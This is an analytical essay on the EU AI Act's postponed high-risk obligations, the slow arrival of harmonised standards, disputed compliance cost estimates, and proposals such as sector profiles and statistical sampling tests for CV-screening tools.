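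The European standards bodies published EN 18286 in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. This first citation came 41 months after the Commission's request for standards. In that time, OpenAI went from GPT-4, then two months old, to GPT-6.

The other standards were still in development in October. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's national standards body, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, data, bias and cybersecurity. The one finished standard concerns the provider's organisation, so the Irish company can already claim the presumption of conformity for its quality system, but not for the accuracy of its tool or the suitability of its data.

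The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. Parliament approved Regulation 2026/1744, which made the change, on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that member governments adopted it on 29 June. The duties had been due to start in August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

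The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The final text uses fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, which could happen. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. The risk management draft dates from May 2026, and the German enquiry on it closed on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. If the draft moves at the pace of EN 18286, it would be cited between spring and autumn 2027, leaving providers a few months to apply a standard that affects the whole design of a product.

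If a provider has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the duties start, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption suits a machine that leaves the factory in its final form, but a software company might release a tool in November 2027 to qualify, and then avoid improvements, or describe them as minor, to stay exempt.

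### What compliance costs

Estimates of compliance costs range from a few thousand euros to several hundred thousand, mainly because some cover a single AI system and others include a company-wide quality management system. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act assumed that an average high-risk system costs €170,000 to supply. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for oversight.

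*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a higher figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for "certain high-risk systems" and attributes it to the Commission. This exceeds the figures in the 2021 proposal, where the provider's costs add up to between €9,000 and €14,500, or at most €22,500 with a year of the user's oversight. It is closer to the upper estimate of 17% of the cost of a system, or about €29,000, in the study behind the proposal. That estimate counts all the required work as new, although careful developers already do some of it. The higher figure may rest on a similar assumption or come from a later document, but it is a poor basis for a budget without its source.

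The quality management system costs far more. The 2021 study estimated that it would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain, and a software company's guide, SoftwareSeni's *Technology Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, still uses these figures. The Commission left this cost out of its main estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. This is plausible for a maker of medical devices, which needs one anyway, but less so for a young company that sells hiring software.

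The cost burdens small firms most because it barely depends on how many products they sell. Over five years, with maintenance from the second year, the system would cost between €477,000 and €614,000. That is about €95,000 to €123,000 a year for a firm with one high-risk product, but only about €5,000 to €6,000 a year per product for a firm with 20.

The best-known high estimate mostly reflects this item. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, Mueller put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. The highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance alone comes to €401,000. The €31 billion total is less well supported. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose researchers worked on the Commission's study, objects that Mueller seems to apply the costs to all investment in AI, while the study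 assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting for this alone would cut the total to about €3 billion. Mueller replies that the real share is the point in dispute.

A 2025 estimate from the German AI Association, €300,000 a year, is close to Mueller's figure for a single firm. It includes more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, and is cited in an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The association represents companies that would have to pay these costs, and the Act does not require an outside certificate for a hiring tool.

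Regulation 2026/1744 lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality system, an option previously limited to the smallest companies. The savings will depend on how simple that system turns out to be. None of these estimates comes from companies that have completed the whole process, because the duties have not yet begun.

### Acceptable risk without a number

The draft risk management standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A general standard could hardly specify them, since it has to cover exam scoring, credit decisions and robot surgery, and no single error rate suits all three. Even for one CV-screening tool, missing a good candidate matters less when a hotel needs 50 summer staff than when a nurse has only one hospital nearby to apply to.

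The provider therefore decides how much risk is acceptable to people who never chose its product. Two providers could sell equally inaccurate tools, but if one set its error limit at 5% and the other at 15%, only the second would pass its own test. Once the Commission cites the standard, a provider that followed the correct procedure to reach a lenient limit could benefit from the presumption of conformity. The draft restrains this discretion by requiring providers to support their criteria with evidence and consider generally accepted good practice in the field. For hiring tools, though, there is little agreement about what good practice is.

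Sector profiles would narrow the choice. A general standard would set the method, and experts in each field would add the measures and limits. EU law is moving towards this approach for products. Regulation 2026/1744 places AI in machinery mainly under the machinery rules and calls for standards that combine the Act's requirements with those for particular products. Hiring has no equivalent product law or safety regulator, so a profile for CV tools would need employers, unions and equality bodies to agree on limits. They might well fail to agree, but their disagreement would at least be public, whereas applicants cannot read the file that contains a provider's criteria.

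Statistical certification would replace part of the judgement with a test. The assessor defines the population, what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate and the confidence required, then draws a random sample. Suppose that the CV tool may reject at most 10% of qualified nurses. Experts identify 200 qualified nurses in a random sample of applications, and the tool passes if it rejects no more than 12 of them. If its true rejection rate is p, the chance that it passes is:

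sum over k from 0 to 12 of C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k)

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k nurses from 200. A tool that rejects 10% of qualified nurses would pass 3% of the time, and one that rejects 5% would pass 80% of the time. The test gives a stronger guarantee than well-kept documentation, and a regulator can repeat it.

The result also holds only for applicants like those in the sample, so a test on nurses in Madrid is weak evidence about cleaners in Cork. If one applicant in five is qualified, experts have to read about 1,000 applications to find 200 qualified applicants, which takes 167 hours at ten minutes each. Checking men and women separately to the same standard would require 200 qualified applicants of each sex. Each new version of the tool needs a fresh sample, because a company that knows the old sample can tune the tool to it. The method tests whether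 a tool meets a limit of 10% but does not show that 10% is the right limit.

Supporters of process standards can fairly point to their durability. A duty to identify misuse, test each version and watch for harm applied as well to the models of 2023 as it does to those of 2026, while a test written for the earlier models might now be too easy or measure the wrong thing. This advantage is large when standards take more than three years to write. But a provider can follow a process without finding anything, and New York's experience shows the value of published numbers that outsiders can check. The two approaches work better together, so the Act could keep the process duties and also require each provider to publish its limit, the population it tested and the result. An employer could then compare tools before buying one.

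### Too heavy, or too late

Some critics think the delay does not go far enough. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) objects to the "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postponed the duties. This is largely right, apart from the relief for small firms and some regulated products. The Irish company will face nearly the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. Banks, whose credit-scoring systems are also high-risk, still welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

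CIO Dive reported that EDRi, a digital rights group in Brussels, criticised the Commission's proposals as part of a "sweeping deregulation agenda". Data protection and discrimination law still protect job applicants, but for another 16 months the Act will not require employers to give recruiters the authority to overrule a CV tool, or providers to look for harm after selling one. Some applicants will wait longer for these protections because older tools are exempt.

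The missing standards justified some delay for small firms, which can't easily work out what "appropriate" accuracy means. They are a weaker reason to postpone employers' duties, because employers don't need a harmonised standard to tell applicants about a tool, keep its logs or stop using it when it seems to be doing harm. The EU could have started those duties in August 2026 and given providers longer to meet the technical requirements. Regulators would then have had more than a year of evidence from recruitment offices while the committees were still writing the standards.
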